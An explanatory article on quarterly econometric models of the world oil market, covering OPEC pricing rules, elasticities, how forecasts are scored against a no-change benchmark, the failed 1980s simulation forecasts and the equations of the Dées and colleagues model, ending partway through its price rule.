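# Quarterly econometric models of the world oil market and what they can forecast

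## The oil market and how forecasts of its price are judged

An econometric model of the world oil market is a set of equations that relates the price of crude oil to how much oil the world consumes, produces and holds in storage. Economists have built such models since the 1970s, and estimate the numbers in the equations from past data, often quarterly. Most of the models give a major role to the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), the producer group led by Saudi Arabia. Economists use the models to explain past price movements, to work out what would happen if, say, OPEC cut its output, and to predict the price. A model that does one of these well won't necessarily do the others well.

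Central banks need oil price forecasts for their economic projections. Alquist, Kilian and Vigfusson (2011) note in *Forecasting the Price of Oil* that airlines also use them to set fares, carmakers to choose which models to sell, and utilities to decide whether to build new plants.

### Which price?

The spot price is the price of oil for delivery now or in the next few weeks. A futures price is the price a buyer and seller agree on today for delivery in a stated later month. It can differ from the spot price traders expect in that month because it may include a payment for bearing risk.

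Crude oil varies in quality and location, so traders price most cargoes at a premium or discount to a benchmark grade. West Texas Intermediate (WTI) is the American benchmark. Garratt, Vahey and Zhang (2018) describe Brent, from the North Sea, as a global price benchmark. Brent's spot price averaged $124 a barrel in October 2026, according to the *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency. That was the highest since July 2022, when the real price, adjusted for inflation to 2026 dollars, averaged $127. The nominal price that buyers paid in July 2022 was lower.

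Economic models mostly use the real price of oil. Alquist and colleagues explain why with a thought experiment. If the US money supply unexpectedly doubled, standard theory predicts that all dollar prices, including oil's, would double too, but this would not be an oil shock.

The data in most models start in the 1970s because the oil market worked differently before then. Until 1972, the Texas Railroad Commission and other state regulators forecast the next month's demand and set the wells' permitted output to match, so the WTI price stayed flat for long stretches and then jumped. A model that fits those years is of little use for forecasting the market that followed. Even after 1973, regulation distorted US domestic prices until the mid-1980s, so many researchers use the price US refiners paid for imported crude instead.

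### OPEC, spare capacity and stocks

OPEC, founded in 1960, produced 28.0 million barrels of crude a day in 2025, 35% of the world total, according to the EIA's *UAE's exit from OPEC+ reduced the group's share of crude oil production* (2026). Since 2016 it has coordinated output with Russia and other producers in a wider group, OPEC+. The main tool is a production target, or quota, for each country.

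To set quotas sensibly, OPEC must first estimate the call on OPEC, which is world oil demand minus non-OPEC supply. Stevens (2005), in *Oil Markets*, judged the data for this so poor that OPEC could only "guess and hope". He traced the price collapse of 1998 to a meeting in Jakarta the previous November, at which OPEC grossly overestimated demand and underestimated its rivals' supply. Quotas are also a poor guide to output. Members have an incentive to cheat by pumping more than their quota, but they can also produce less. Enerdata's *OPEC+ keeps November 2026 production targets unchanged amid supply disruptions* (2026) records a Saudi target of 10.5 million barrels a day for that month, but war had disrupted exports from the Gulf, and MEED's *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026) reported that most Gulf members were producing well below their targets.

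Spare capacity is the oil that OPEC could produce but doesn't, and capacity utilisation is actual production as a share of possible production. The quarterly model that Dées, Karadeloglou, Kaufmann and Sánchez published in 2007 includes capacity utilisation in its price equation. Utilisation can't be measured directly, and estimates of it differ. The EIA estimates that the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which left OPEC on 1 May 2026, produced 3.4 million barrels a day in 2025 from a capacity of 4.2 million, a utilisation of 81%. The Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, put it at 66% for the same year.

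The other cushion is stocks, which refiners, traders and producers hold for ordinary business and governments hold for emergencies. After war closed the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf's outlet to the sea, in 2026, the International Energy Agency coordinated a release of 400 million barrels, the largest emergency release ever. Baumeister, Clark and Huber (2026), in *Fueling Inflation Risks*, model the release as lasting about 120 days, or 3.3 million barrels a day, which is about 4% of world crude production in 2025. They stress that stocks are finite. Once stocks fall to the minimum that pipelines and terminals need to function, the market has to adjust entirely through the price.

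### Why a small shortfall moves the price so much

How far the price must move depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. In the short run, both oil demand and oil supply respond very weakly to price, because commuters still have to get to work and new wells take time to drill. In *OPEC's Impact on Oil Price Volatility*, Pierru, Smith and Zamrik cite earlier work by Smith suggesting a short-run elasticity of −0.05 for demand and 0.05 for supply. At those values, a 1% rise in price would reduce consumption by 0.05% and raise production by 0.05%.

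Now suppose that 2% of world supply stops, and that neither spare capacity nor stocks fill any of the gap. Each 1% on the price closes 0.1 percentage points of it, half through lower consumption and half through extra output. So:

price rise = shortfall ÷ combined elasticity = 2% ÷ 0.1 = 20%

Oil at $80 goes to $96. Consumption falls by 1%, other producers add 1%, and the market balances again.

A forecaster could know the exact size of a disruption and still be badly wrong about the price, because the estimate depends on elasticities that economists disagree about. Pierru and colleagues also try a demand elasticity of −0.26, from work by Kilian and Murphy that allows for speculative stocks, and assume no supply response. The same 2% shortfall then raises the price by about 8%. They also consider monthly elasticities as low as 0.01 in magnitude for both supply and demand, which would imply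 a doubling of the price, although such simple arithmetic is only a rough guide for changes that large.

Low elasticities also explain OPEC's influence over prices. With Smith's values and a 35% market share, a 1% cut in OPEC's output reduces world supply by 0.35% and raises the price by about 4%. OPEC can also limit price rises by using its spare capacity when supply from other producers is disrupted. Pierru and colleagues estimate that this has reduced price volatility, perhaps by as much as half. Elasticities rise over longer periods, as drivers replace their cars and companies drill new wells, so part of the initial price jump fades.

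### What is inside a structural model

A structural model is a system of equations, each describing how one group behaves. One equation might relate consumers' demand to income and price, another might relate non-OPEC output to price and costs, and a third might describe how OPEC responds to the market. Solving the equations together gives the price and the quantities.

An exogenous variable is an input that the model takes as given and the forecaster must supply, such as economic growth or OPEC's quotas. The modeller decides which variables to treat as exogenous, and the choice can be doubtful. Alquist and colleagues argue that even a cartel that did set the price would respond to the state of the US economy, and that its members' willingness to keep to their agreement should vary with the world business cycle. If so, a model that takes quotas as given leaves out part of what moves the price.

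Exogenous variables also lead to two kinds of forecast. An unconditional forecast predicts what will happen, while a conditional forecast, or scenario, predicts what will happen if stated assumptions come true. Kilian published both kinds as of December 2010, when the real price of oil imported by US refiners was $97. The unconditional forecast was a rise to $105 after one quarter. If Libya had stopped all production in January 2011, all else equal, the forecast price would have risen as high as $115.

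Conditional forecasts are hard to score. Baumeister and colleagues assumed that oil stocks would fall to their lowest level on record by the end of June 2026, and derived a Brent price of $140 for October. The actual price, on their measure, was $125. Part of that $15 gap may come from the assumption about stocks, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of their equations. They describe the exercise as a worst-case analysis, not a forecast.

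Several structural models rest on one further idea. The oil price wanders: it has no fixed level to which it reliably returns. Many of the variables that might explain it wander too, and two wandering series can appear closely related by pure accident. Economists call such series *cointegrated* when some combination of them does not wander, so that the gap between the price and the level implied by the other variables keeps closing. That implied level is the long-run relation. An *error-correction* equation then describes how the gap closes:

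change in price = −α × (last quarter's price − last quarter's long-run level) + short-run effects

Here α is the share of the gap that closes each quarter. In an invented example, the price is $100, the long-run level is $80 and α is 0.25. If nothing else affects the price, it falls by $5 in the first quarter, then by $3.75, then by $2.81, and after a year about a third of the gap is left. An equation like this can be quite informative about where the price is heading but nearly useless for forecasting the next quarter, because the short-run effects may be much larger than a $5 correction. The long-run level also changes whenever the exogenous variables do.

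### Scoring a forecast

Oil price forecasts are usually judged against the no-change, or random-walk, forecast, which is the latest price. This forecast is hard to improve on because if traders were confident that oil would be much more expensive in three months, they would buy it now and store it, raising today's price until the profit was gone. Alquist and Kilian (2010) tested a range of methods over the period from 1991 to early 2007. At horizons of one to twelve months, the no-change forecast tended to be more accurate than other econometric models and much more accurate than surveys of professional forecasters.

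Models still have some room to do better. Alquist and colleagues point to evidence that the oil price, unlike share or bond prices, does not respond systematically within a month to news about the US economy. If the price reflects some information only slowly, that information might help to predict it.

The standard measure of accuracy is the mean squared prediction error (MSPE), which is the average of the squared forecast errors. The MSPE ratio is a model's MSPE divided by that of the no-change forecast, so a ratio below one means the model was more accurate. A second measure, the success ratio, is the share of periods in which the model correctly predicted whether the price would rise or fall. Guesses made by tossing a coin would be right about 50% of the time.

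The two measures can disagree completely. All prices in the table are invented. The price starts at $80, and each forecast is for one quarter ahead.

| Quarter | Actual price | No-change forecast | Squared error | Model forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $84 | $80 | 16 | $90 | 36 |
| 2 | $82 | $84 | 4 | $78 | 16 |
| 3 | $87 | $82 | 25 | $91 | 16 |
| 4 | $85 | $87 | 4 | $82 | 9 |
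| Mean | | | 12.25 | | 19.25 |

The model predicted the direction correctly in all four quarters. Its MSPE ratio is 19.25 ÷ 12.25, or 1.57, so by the standard measure it did much worse than a forecast of no change. The moves it predicted were too large. A forecast with the right direction has a smaller error than a no-change forecast only if the predicted move is less than twice the actual one. In the first quarter, the model predicted a rise of $10 and the price rose by $4. The model had the smaller error only in the third quarter, when it predicted a rise of $9 and the price rose by $5. It would have been useful to a trader who only needed to know whether to buy or sell, but not to a central bank that used the $90 figure in its inflation forecast.

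Squaring also gives a few volatile quarters great weight, since one error of $40 counts as much as a hundred errors of $4. In oil, those are the quarters that forecasters miss. *Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution* (Bjørnland, Hardy and Korobilis, 2026) lists the collapse of 2014 to 2016, the negative prices of April 2020 and the spike of 2022, none of which futures markets or econometric models anticipated. A model's ranking can therefore depend on whether the test period includes one of these episodes.

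A no-change forecast can use either the previous month's average price or the price at the end of that month. Most studies forecast the monthly average, and for a long time they used the previous month's average as the no-change forecast. Suppose the price climbs steadily from $80 to $90 during a month and then stays there. The month's average is $85, so the no-change forecast for the next month is $5 too low, whereas a forecast based on the latest price would be correct. Kilian reported that some models had an MSPE up to 25% below that of the no-change forecast one month ahead. In *Forecasts of the real price of oil revisited*, Ellwanger and Snudden (2023) replaced the monthly average with the end-of-month price. One step ahead, every existing forecast that had beaten the old benchmark did worse than the new one. Bjørnland and colleagues nevertheless kept the monthly average, explaining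 that the consumer price index they need to calculate real prices is published only once a month.

A fair test also has to use periods that were not used to estimate the model, because with enough variables an economist can fit almost any stretch of history. In these out-of-sample tests, the researcher typically estimates the model on data up to some date, forecasts the period that follows, then moves the date forward and repeats.

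A test can also let in later information in a subtler way, because the historical data that researchers download today often differ from what forecasters had at the time. Kilian notes that the first estimate of a month's world oil production may take months to appear, and that statisticians then keep revising it. Baumeister and Kilian (2011) dealt with this in *Real-Time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil* by assembling the figures as they stood in each month from January 1991 to December 2010. Capacity estimates are revised too. In December 2025 the EIA (2025) changed its definitions of OPEC's capacity, took in newer information, and raised its estimate for 2024 by 0.22 million barrels a day and for 2025 by 0.37 million. Testing a model on 2024 with the current figures therefore means using a capacity estimate that forecasters did not have that year.

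Forecasts from structural models are harder to judge because they also require values for the exogenous variables. If a researcher uses the economic growth and OPEC quotas that actually occurred, the test shows how well the equations predict the price when those values are known. A forecaster at the time had to guess them, and could have missed the price by a wide margin even with sound equations.

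## The OPEC simulation models of the 1970s and 1980s and their failed price forecasts

The Arab oil embargo of 1973–74 led to a fourfold rise in the price of crude, and governments and oil companies wanted to know what OPEC would charge next. By the late 1970s at least thirty models of the world oil market were publicly available, according to *The Target Capacity-Utilization Model of OPEC* (Powell, 1990). Their builders disagreed most about how to represent OPEC. Some assumed that OPEC calculated the most profitable price path for a finite resource. Others thought neither OPEC nor anyone else could do this calculation, and modelled OPEC as following a rule of thumb.

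### Optimal price paths

The first approach goes back to a 1931 argument by the economist Harold Hotelling. The owner of an oilfield can sell a barrel now and invest the proceeds, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. If owners expect the profit on a barrel to grow more slowly than money in the bank, they pump more now and today's price falls. If they expect it to grow faster, they hold back and today's price rises. They are indifferent only when the profit grows at the rate of interest. Marshalla (1977), in *Intertemporal Efficiency and the World Price of Oil*, built a model on this result, which in simplified form is:

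price in year t = extraction cost + initial scarcity rent × (1 + interest rate)^t

The scarcity rent is the part of the price that owners earn because the oil is limited. To find it, the modeller works backwards from the day the oil runs out. Suppose that extraction costs $5 a barrel, that buyers will switch entirely to a substitute once oil reaches $60, that the oil will last 30 years and that the interest rate is 5%. The final scarcity rent is then $55. Discounted over 30 years, that is worth $12.73 now, so oil should cost $17.73 today. At an interest rate of 10% it should cost $8.15. (A full model would also recalculate the date on which the oil runs out.)

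Marshalla concluded from estimates of world demand, reserves and the cost of synthetic fuels that an efficient price would be well below the one OPEC was charging. Most of OPEC's profit therefore came from market power. Stephen Salant's model included that market power explicitly. Hoyler (1983) explained to the US Defense Department in *Forecasting Models for Energy Policymaking* that Salant treated OPEC as a dominant seller surrounded by small producers who take the price as given. In the model, the price starts between the competitive and monopoly levels. It rises at the rate of interest until the small producers have sold all their oil, and more slowly after that.

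These models assume near-perfect foresight, so they produce smooth paths and are little help to a forecaster dealing with an embargo or a revolution. Powell, in *An Evaluation of Behavioral Simulation Models of OPEC*, lists several drawbacks, including that the models' starting price need not match the actual price of oil. The economist Morris Adelman objected more fundamentally that the premise of a fixed stock was wrong, because mineral prices had nearly always fallen over time, as better knowledge more than made up for poorer deposits.

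### The target capacity utilisation rule

Gately, Kyle and Fischer (1977) originated the idea of modelling OPEC by rules of thumb in *Strategies for OPEC's Pricing Decisions*. The rule that became popular links the price to capacity utilisation. For each year, the model calculates the call on OPEC using world demand, which depends on income and on current and past prices, and OPEC produces exactly that amount. OPEC raises the price the following year if utilisation is above a target, usually about 80%, and lowers it if utilisation is below the target.

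In most versions the price rises fast above the target and falls slowly below it. In their 1977 article, the three economists had advised OPEC to do nearly the opposite, raising the price "only gradually" and cutting it "aggressively" when necessary to defend its market (quoted in Gately, 1986, *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse*). Later modellers were trying to describe OPEC's actual behaviour, which since 1973 had been the reverse of this advice.

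Powell's version of the rule, which closely follows the one used by the EIA, is:

annual price change in per cent = −45 + 9 ÷ (1 − utilisation)

The percentage change in price is 9 divided by the unused share of capacity, minus 45. At 80% utilisation, 9 ÷ 0.2 is 45, so the price doesn't change. The price rises by 45% at 90% utilisation and falls by 27% at 50%. As utilisation approaches 100%, the increase has no upper limit.

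In Powell's test market, for example, oil costs $20 a barrel and the world uses 50 million barrels a day. Other producers supply 30 million, and OPEC supplies 20 million from a capacity of 25 million, so its utilisation is 80%. If OPEC adds 10 million barrels a day of capacity, utilisation drops to 20 ÷ 35, or 57%, and the formula gives −45 + 9 ÷ 0.43, a price cut of 24%.

Consumers and rival producers respond slowly to price changes. Powell's long-run elasticities are −0.6 for demand and 0.2 for non-OPEC supply, and full adjustment takes about twelve years. The table assumes that a quarter of the remaining adjustment happens each year, so adjustment is nearly complete after twelve years.

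| Year | Price change | Price | OPEC output (million barrels a day) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | $20.00 | 20.0 | 57% |
| 1 | −24% | $15.20 | 22.6 | 65% |
| 2 | −20% | $12.20 | 27.0 | 77% |
| 3 | −6% | $11.50 | 30.9 | 88% |
| 4 | +32% | $15.20 | 30.8 | 88% |
| 5 | +30% | $19.80 | 28.2 | 81% |
| 6 | +1% | $20.10 | 26.1 | 75% |

In year 7 the price falls again, by nearly 10%. The market has an equilibrium at about $16 and 28 million barrels a day, but the price overshoots it in both directions. In year 3, OPEC is still cutting the price even though its earlier cuts are already enough to raise demand beyond what it wants to supply. The pricing rule depends only on last year's utilisation, so it doesn't account for delayed responses to earlier price changes.

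### Ten models, one set of assumptions

In 1980 and 1981 the Energy Modeling Forum, a Stanford University group that runs rival models on the same inputs, compared ten of the best-known oil models. Salant's was the only one in which OPEC maximised its wealth over time. Powell counted seven models that used some form of the capacity rule, while the economist James Griffin counted nine. The forum's *EMF 6 World Oil* (1982) covers a reference case and eleven other scenarios, including low economic growth, a supply disruption and a technological breakthrough.

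The reference case assumed annual growth of 3% in developed countries and 5% in less developed ones. A 1% price rise would reduce oil demand by 0.04% in the short run and 0.4% in the long run. OPEC's capacity stayed at 34 million barrels a day in every model but one.

The projections differed widely even when the models used the same assumptions. Hoyler compared seven simulation models and found reference-case prices of $37 to $66 for 1990 and $39 to $88 for 2000, in 1981 dollars. The spread widened in harsher scenarios. OILMAR's projected price for 2000 was $57 with low growth and $417 with a disruption and unresponsive demand. But no model, in any scenario, projected a lower price in 2000 than in 1980. The Forum's report forecast a soft market in the early 1980s, then prices above the 1980 level by 1990. It described the main uncertainty as how rapidly prices would rise.

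The price instead fell from an average of $37 in 1981 to $27 in 1985, as EIA staff recount in *International Oil Supplies and Demands*, the Energy Modeling Forum's report on a later comparison. By July 1986 it was $12. In 2000, American refiners paid about $28 for imported crude, which is less than $20 in 1981 dollars.

Gately scored the projections for 1980 to 1985, using the low-growth scenario because it was closest to what happened. Only three of the ten models projected a fall in price, and each predicted less than half of the actual decline. These were the model of Nazli Choucri, one from the US Department of Energy, and the model of Gately, Kyle and Fischer. The other seven projected flat or rising prices, so a no-change forecast would have been at least as accurate as any of those seven. Only Choucri's model came near the actual drop of 12 million barrels a day in demand for OPEC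 oil.

A few people had predicted the fall in prices. Arlon Tussing, who relied on history and economic reasoning rather than a system of equations, argued in early 1983 that the price would probably fall to between $10 and $18. Tussing thought oil prices would inevitably move in cycles, because supply and demand both respond weakly to price at first and strongly later. One accurate forecast doesn't prove the method, but the simulation models also included these slow responses, with estimates that turned out to be too small.

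### Wrong inputs and wrong equations

Huntington (1994), in *Oil Price Forecasting in the 1980s*, traced the errors in forecasts made in 1980. Up to 1986, most of the gap between projected and actual prices came from the economic growth assumptions that forecasters fed into the models and from supply conditions outside OPEC. After 1986, the way the models represented the adjustment of demand to price became a particularly troublesome source of error.

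The inputs were certainly wrong. Even the low-growth scenario assumed growth of about 2.3% a year, but actual growth was 2.1% in the developed countries of the OECD and 1.6% elsewhere. Few of the models showed any increase in non-OPEC production, yet it was 15% higher in 1985 than in 1980, although prices had been falling for most of that time. Companies had started exploring when oil was expensive and had already sunk much of the cost by the time prices fell.

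Errors like these can cause larger percentage errors in the call on OPEC, because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose that in Powell's test market, world demand turns out 4% lower than the forecaster assumed and non-OPEC supply 5% higher. The call on OPEC is then 48 − 31.5, or 16.5 million barrels a day, almost 18% below the 20 million the forecaster expected. With capacity at 25 million, utilisation is 66% and the rule lowers the price by 19% in the next year alone.

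Gately tested more directly whether forecast errors came from a model's inputs or its equations. For the six largest OECD economies, he estimated how oil demand depended on income and on current and past prices, using data only up to 1982, and then forecast demand in 1985. When he used actual growth and prices, the combined forecast was only 0.07 million barrels a day too low, out of 27.5 million. When he assumed constant prices and the faster growth of the late 1970s, it was 1.2 million too high.

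The first result makes the equations look slightly more accurate than they were, because Japan's demand came out half a million barrels too low and Italy's 0.2 million too high, and these errors offset each other. But the test suggests that an economist in 1982 could have foreseen weak demand, given the right growth rates. Much of the weakness was a delayed reaction to the price increases of the 1970s. Gately's equation for France implies that a 1% price rise cuts demand by 0.18% in the first year and by 0.72% eventually. He concluded that the Forum's common assumptions had understated both the response to price and how much of it was still to come.

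Forecasters soon changed their inputs. Hoyler shows that the consulting firm Data Resources cut its long-range price forecast sharply between 1981 and 1983 without changing the structure of its models. In surveys by the International Energy Workshop, the median forecast for 2000 fell as steeply as the price between 1981 and 1986. Gately thought this was an overreaction. He argued in 1986 that growing demand and limited non-OPEC supply would still raise the price substantially over the next two decades, and some of his own simulations put oil at $55 to $60 by 2000, in 1985 dollars. Those simulations were much further off than forecasts that had simply followed the price down were likely to be.

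Griffin, commenting on Gately's article at the time, blamed the models' high price projections on their assumption that OPEC's capacity was fixed. If demand for OPEC oil keeps growing and capacity does not, the price has to rise until it eliminates the extra demand, so the assumption almost guaranteed high projections. Known reserves would have allowed far more production, and Adelman estimated that OPEC could build up to 60 million barrels a day of capacity at a marginal cost of $5 a barrel. Griffin saw no reason why countries with huge reserves would leave capacity at its 1970s level for another fifteen years.

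Economists also still disagreed about oil demand at the end of the 1980s. In 1989 and 1990 the Energy Modeling Forum compared eleven models, with a working group that included Robert Kaufmann, who later co-authored the Dées model. A 1% increase in the market economies' combined GDP implied 0.4% more oil demand by 2010 in one model and more than 1.2% in another.

### Was there ever a rule?

Faulty inputs only partly explain why the forecasts missed the 1986 price collapse, because the models' pricing rule did not allow for Saudi Arabia's change of policy. Saudi Arabia had been cutting its output to support the price while other OPEC members exceeded their quotas, and by the summer of 1985 it was producing less than 3 million barrels a day. It then decided to win back its market share and let the price fall. Gately estimates that a shortfall of 3 or 4 million barrels a day in the demand for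 OPEC oil, relative to what forecasters could reasonably have expected in 1982, was enough to push the Saudis to that point.

Powell's formula gives a price fall of 28% for 1986, based on OPEC's 1985 output of about 16 million barrels a day, or 47% of its capacity of 34 million. Powell puts the actual fall at 47%. Even if OPEC had shut every well, the formula would have given a fall of only 36%. In the first half of 1986 OPEC was still using only about 53% of its capacity. At that level the formula gives another fall of roughly a quarter for 1987, but the price rose that year.

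The evidence for the rule had been thin from the start. The EIA drew its curve through ten annual observations, from 1975 to 1984. Powell points out that only two of them, 1979 and 1980, had utilisation well above 80%, so the steep part of the curve rests on the aftermath of the Iranian revolution. In four of the other years utilisation was near 80% and the price barely moved, and in the remaining four both were low or falling. Moving one of the two high points would change the curve considerably.

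The data were also unreliable. William Hogan and Paul Leiby, whose work Powell cites, found estimates of OPEC's capacity for a single year that differed by as much as 7 million barrels a day. The rule fitted best with the EIA's own capacity figures. Hogan and Leiby also noted that the dollar price was a poor guide to what most importers paid. In 1984 it fell by $1.50 for American refiners, while exchange rates raised the effective price for other importers by $1.

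A different reason for doubt is that the price moves in cycles in Powell's simulations, and Powell saw little sign of such cycles in the actual market since 1973, where the price had tended to stay where a shock left it. With fixed capacity and a demand curve shifting out by 6% a year, the simulated price swings kept growing, and after twenty years the price had reached five times its starting level. Even in the calmer case worked through above, the price goes through a cycle every five or six years.

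He also argues that the rule serves OPEC badly. In the test market, OPEC's revenue under the rule settles at $450 million a day, while a price of $9.50 would bring in $497 million. But by Powell's own elasticities, OPEC would have to sell about 52 million barrels a day at $9.50, and it has capacity for only 35 million. Running at full capacity would bring in roughly $480 million, so the rule costs OPEC less than Powell suggests. Suranovic (1993), in *Does a Target-Capacity Utilization Rule Fulfill OPEC Economic Objectives*, reached a similar conclusion using the EIA's model. When supply and demand respond with a lag, OPEC may do best with low prices interrupted by a price shock lasting a year or two, and the rule doesn't produce this pattern.

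Gately's defence was that OPEC never had the information to do better. He described it as a loosely disciplined cartel "groping toward" a good price path without knowing the elasticities. Its real aim was revenue, but utilisation was something it could observe and react to. In *Strategies for OPEC's Pricing and Output Decisions*, Gately (1995) made the same point about the price doubling of 1979–80, which he called unwise but said could have paid off under other market conditions. He also claimed that changing the target or the shape of the curve would shift price changes by a few years without altering the general path. Powell found no direct evidence for this and thought the 1977 article suggested the opposite.

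Gately's account is a plausible description of a cartel that reacts to what it sees, but it doesn't explain why OPEC should react to utilisation in particular. Powell tried an alternative in which OPEC adjusts the price to hit a revenue target. That version was steadier after a single shock, but when demand and the revenue target both grew by 5% a year, OPEC kept moving further from its target. Powell doubted that the sparse historical data could show which rule was right. Dées and colleagues later kept utilisation as one of several influences on the price and estimated its effect from quarterly data.

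The simulation models were more useful when the forecaster chose a price and used the model to work out its consequences. Gately did this to make sense of 1986, using starting prices of $26, $18 and $10. At $26, Saudi Arabia and its neighbours would have to hold back output for another ten years. At $18 they would sell enough extra oil in 1986 to earn about as much as before, but at $10 their revenue would drop by almost 20%. He concluded that the Saudis had good reason to let the price fall, that $12 was too low even for them, and that OPEC's August 1986 agreement to cut production would hold. The price did recover in 1987.

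## The quarterly model of Dées and co-authors: its equations

The EIA's older rule had capacity utilisation as its only input. *Modelling the world oil market* (Dées, Karadeloglou and colleagues, 2007) added OPEC's quotas, its production above quota and the level of oil stocks. The paper's structural model also has equations for oil demand and for supply from producers outside OPEC.

The model's price equation is a price rule, which sets the price from market conditions and OPEC's behaviour without solving for the price at which supply equals demand. Supply and demand can differ in any quarter, and the difference goes into or comes out of storage.

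### The Project LINK model

Kaufmann had built an earlier oil model for Project LINK, a network that joins national macroeconomic models. Such a network needs an oil model because the oil price affects growth in every country, and their combined growth affects the oil price. *A model of the world oil market for Project LINK* (Kaufmann, 1995) is subtitled "Integrating economics, geology and politics", a description that also fits the 2007 model.

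Longo, Manera and colleagues (2007) summarise its price equation in *Evaluating the Empirical Performance of Alternative Econometric Models for Oil Price Forecasting*. The real price of imported oil depends on world oil demand, OECD oil stocks, OPEC's capacity, and capacity utilisation in both OPEC and the United States. The data are annual and run from 1954 to 1989. US utilisation presumably matters because the Texas Railroad Commission and other regulators held American wells below capacity for about half of that period.

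The equation also contains dummy variables for OPEC's strategic behaviour and for the 1974 oil shock. A dummy variable equals one in chosen periods and zero in others, so it can absorb a jump in the price whatever the cause. Longo and colleagues report that the equation explains a high percentage of price changes between 1956 and 1989. Some of that fit must come from the dummies, which would not have helped a forecaster in 1973.

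The later versions use quarterly data. *Does OPEC Matter?* (Kaufmann, Dées and colleagues, 2004) estimates the price equation for 1986 to 2000, and the 2007 model extends the period to 1984–2002 (76 quarters). Both versions replace the OPEC dummies with quotas and overproduction, which a forecaster can look up or at least make assumptions about. Neither period includes the price shocks of the 1970s.

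### Demand by region

In each region, oil demand depends on domestic economic activity and the real price of oil. A standard equation of this kind is:

log of demand = a + b × log of GDP + c × log of the real oil price

Because everything is in logs, b and c are elasticities. In error-correction form, this equation gives the long-run level of demand.

An equation that left out the price could badly misjudge how growth affects oil use. Golombek, Irarrazabal and Ma (2015), in *OPEC's market power*, compared changes in world GDP with changes in world oil consumption. The simple relationship was −0.65 for 1973–1985, as though growth reduced oil use, but 0.53 for 1986–1997 and 0.54 for 1998–2009. The negative figure comes from a period when oil was expensive and people were learning to use less of it.

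Estimating demand separately for each region makes sense because oil demand responds differently to income across regions. Golombek and colleagues cite work by Gately and Huntington that put the income elasticity at 0.55 in the OECD and 1.17 in a group of other countries that includes China and India. Suppose the OECD uses 48 million barrels a day and everyone else uses 27 million. If all economies grow by 3%, demand rises by 1.74 million barrels a day. If the OECD grows by 2% and the rest by 5%, demand rises by 2.11 million, even though average growth weighted by oil use is almost the same.

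Taxes also differ between countries. Hansen and Lindholt (2004) estimate in *The market power of OPEC 1973-2001* that the average consumer price, including taxes, refining and transport, was between 130% and 260% of the producer price. If those extra costs are fixed sums per barrel, a 10% rise in the crude price raises the consumer price by about 8% at the low end of that range and less than 4% at the high end.

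### Non-OPEC supply and the Hubbert curve

Dées and colleagues treat producers outside OPEC as competitive firms, which take the oil price as given and produce more when it rises. Hansen and Lindholt tested this assumption on monthly data for 1973 to 2001 and found that it described those producers well. In the Dées model, however, geology and institutions limit how much these producers can respond to the price.

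The geological part goes back to the American geologist M. King Hubbert, who argued in 1956 that an oil region's output follows a bell-shaped curve. Production grows quickly at first because each discovery makes the next one easier. Later it slows because companies have already found the large fields. The standard formula is:

annual production = k × cumulative production × (1 − cumulative production ÷ total recoverable oil)

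Here k sets how fast production grows at the start. Production peaks when half the recoverable oil has been extracted. In an invented region with 200 billion barrels of recoverable oil and a k of 0.06, cumulative production at the peak is 100 billion barrels and annual production is 0.06 × 100 × 0.5, or 3 billion. Annual production falls to about 2.75 billion barrels ten years after the peak and about 2.13 billion after twenty.

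On its own, the curve allows no role for the oil price. Kaufmann's way around this, which he had developed for American oil, was to fit the curve first and then use economic variables to explain why actual production departed from it. With Cutler Cleveland, he also studied the economic, geological and institutional determinants of output in the lower 48 states. In simplified form, a supply equation of this type is:

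log of output = a + b × log of the output implied by the curve + c × log of the real oil price + institutional effects

If the curve implies 3 billion barrels a year and c is 0.1, a 10% higher price adds about 1%, or 30 million barrels. The same price rise adds fewer barrels when the region is well past its peak. In their simulations, Dées and colleagues found that both demand and non-OPEC supply were rather inelastic.

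The curve is most useful for mature regions with stable politics. Non-OPEC production fell temporarily between 1989 and 1994, mainly because the Soviet Union collapsed, and nobody could have predicted that from an estimate of recoverable oil. Hansen and Lindholt avoided the problem by treating net exports from the former Soviet Union and China as exogenous. A fixed total of recoverable oil is also hard to defend when technology improves. US output peaked in 1970, as Hubbert had said it might, but shale drilling raised it above that peak in 2018.

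### How OPEC decides what to produce

Definitions of the call on OPEC vary slightly. The European Central Bank's *Monthly Bulletin* (ECB, 2012) subtracted the output of OPEC members without a quota as well as non-OPEC supply, because it was describing the demand that the quota members had to meet. According to a commentary published by Project Syndicate, many forecasters assume that OPEC will produce the call, whether or not its members are willing or able to. The Dées model can represent more than one kind of OPEC behaviour, so its user has to choose one.

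Economists have several theories of that behaviour. In *Modeling OPEC Production*, a presentation to Project LINK, Kaufmann (2005) listed four:

- Competitive producers pump more when the price rises.
- A cartel restricts output to raise the price.
- Countries with a revenue target need to sell less oil when the price is high, so they cut output.
- Companies that fear losing their oilfields pump quickly while they still own them.

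James Griffin had proposed a popular test of such theories in 1985. For each OPEC country, it relates output to the oil price and to the output of the other members:

log of a country's output = a + γ × log of the price + β × log of other members' output

A positive γ suggests competition, and a negative γ suggests some other behaviour. If β is one and γ is zero, the country keeps a constant share of OPEC's production. Earlier studies generally found a negative γ and a β different from zero, which looked like evidence of a partly effective cartel.

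This evidence is weak. Hansen and Lindholt repeat James Smith's point that competitive producers' output would also rise and fall together, because they all face the same changes in demand and costs. They also object that most of these tests leave out production costs. Kaufmann objected that the regressions assume price causes production, an assumption he rejected on statistical grounds.

Kaufmann instead added each country's quota, capacity and reserves to the equation. A coefficient of one on the quota means that output moves one for one with the quota. The estimate was 1.00 for Iran and 0.94 for Saudi Arabia, but only 0.48 for the UAE and 0.08 for Indonesia. He concluded that OPEC is an effective cartel that influences production through quotas. That seems too strong, because some members' output barely followed their quotas, although the output of Saudi Arabia, the member that matters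 most, followed its quota closely.

He also found that higher prices encouraged most members to produce more. The coefficients on price were largest for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which had the lowest average utilisation of the seven countries, at 74% and 82%. Countries already producing near capacity had little room to increase output.

### The price rule

Kaufmann and colleagues explain the real oil price with four variables. Written as a long-run relation, the rule is:

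real price = a − b₁ × days of stocks − b₂ × quota − b₃ × overproduction + b₄ × capacity utilisation

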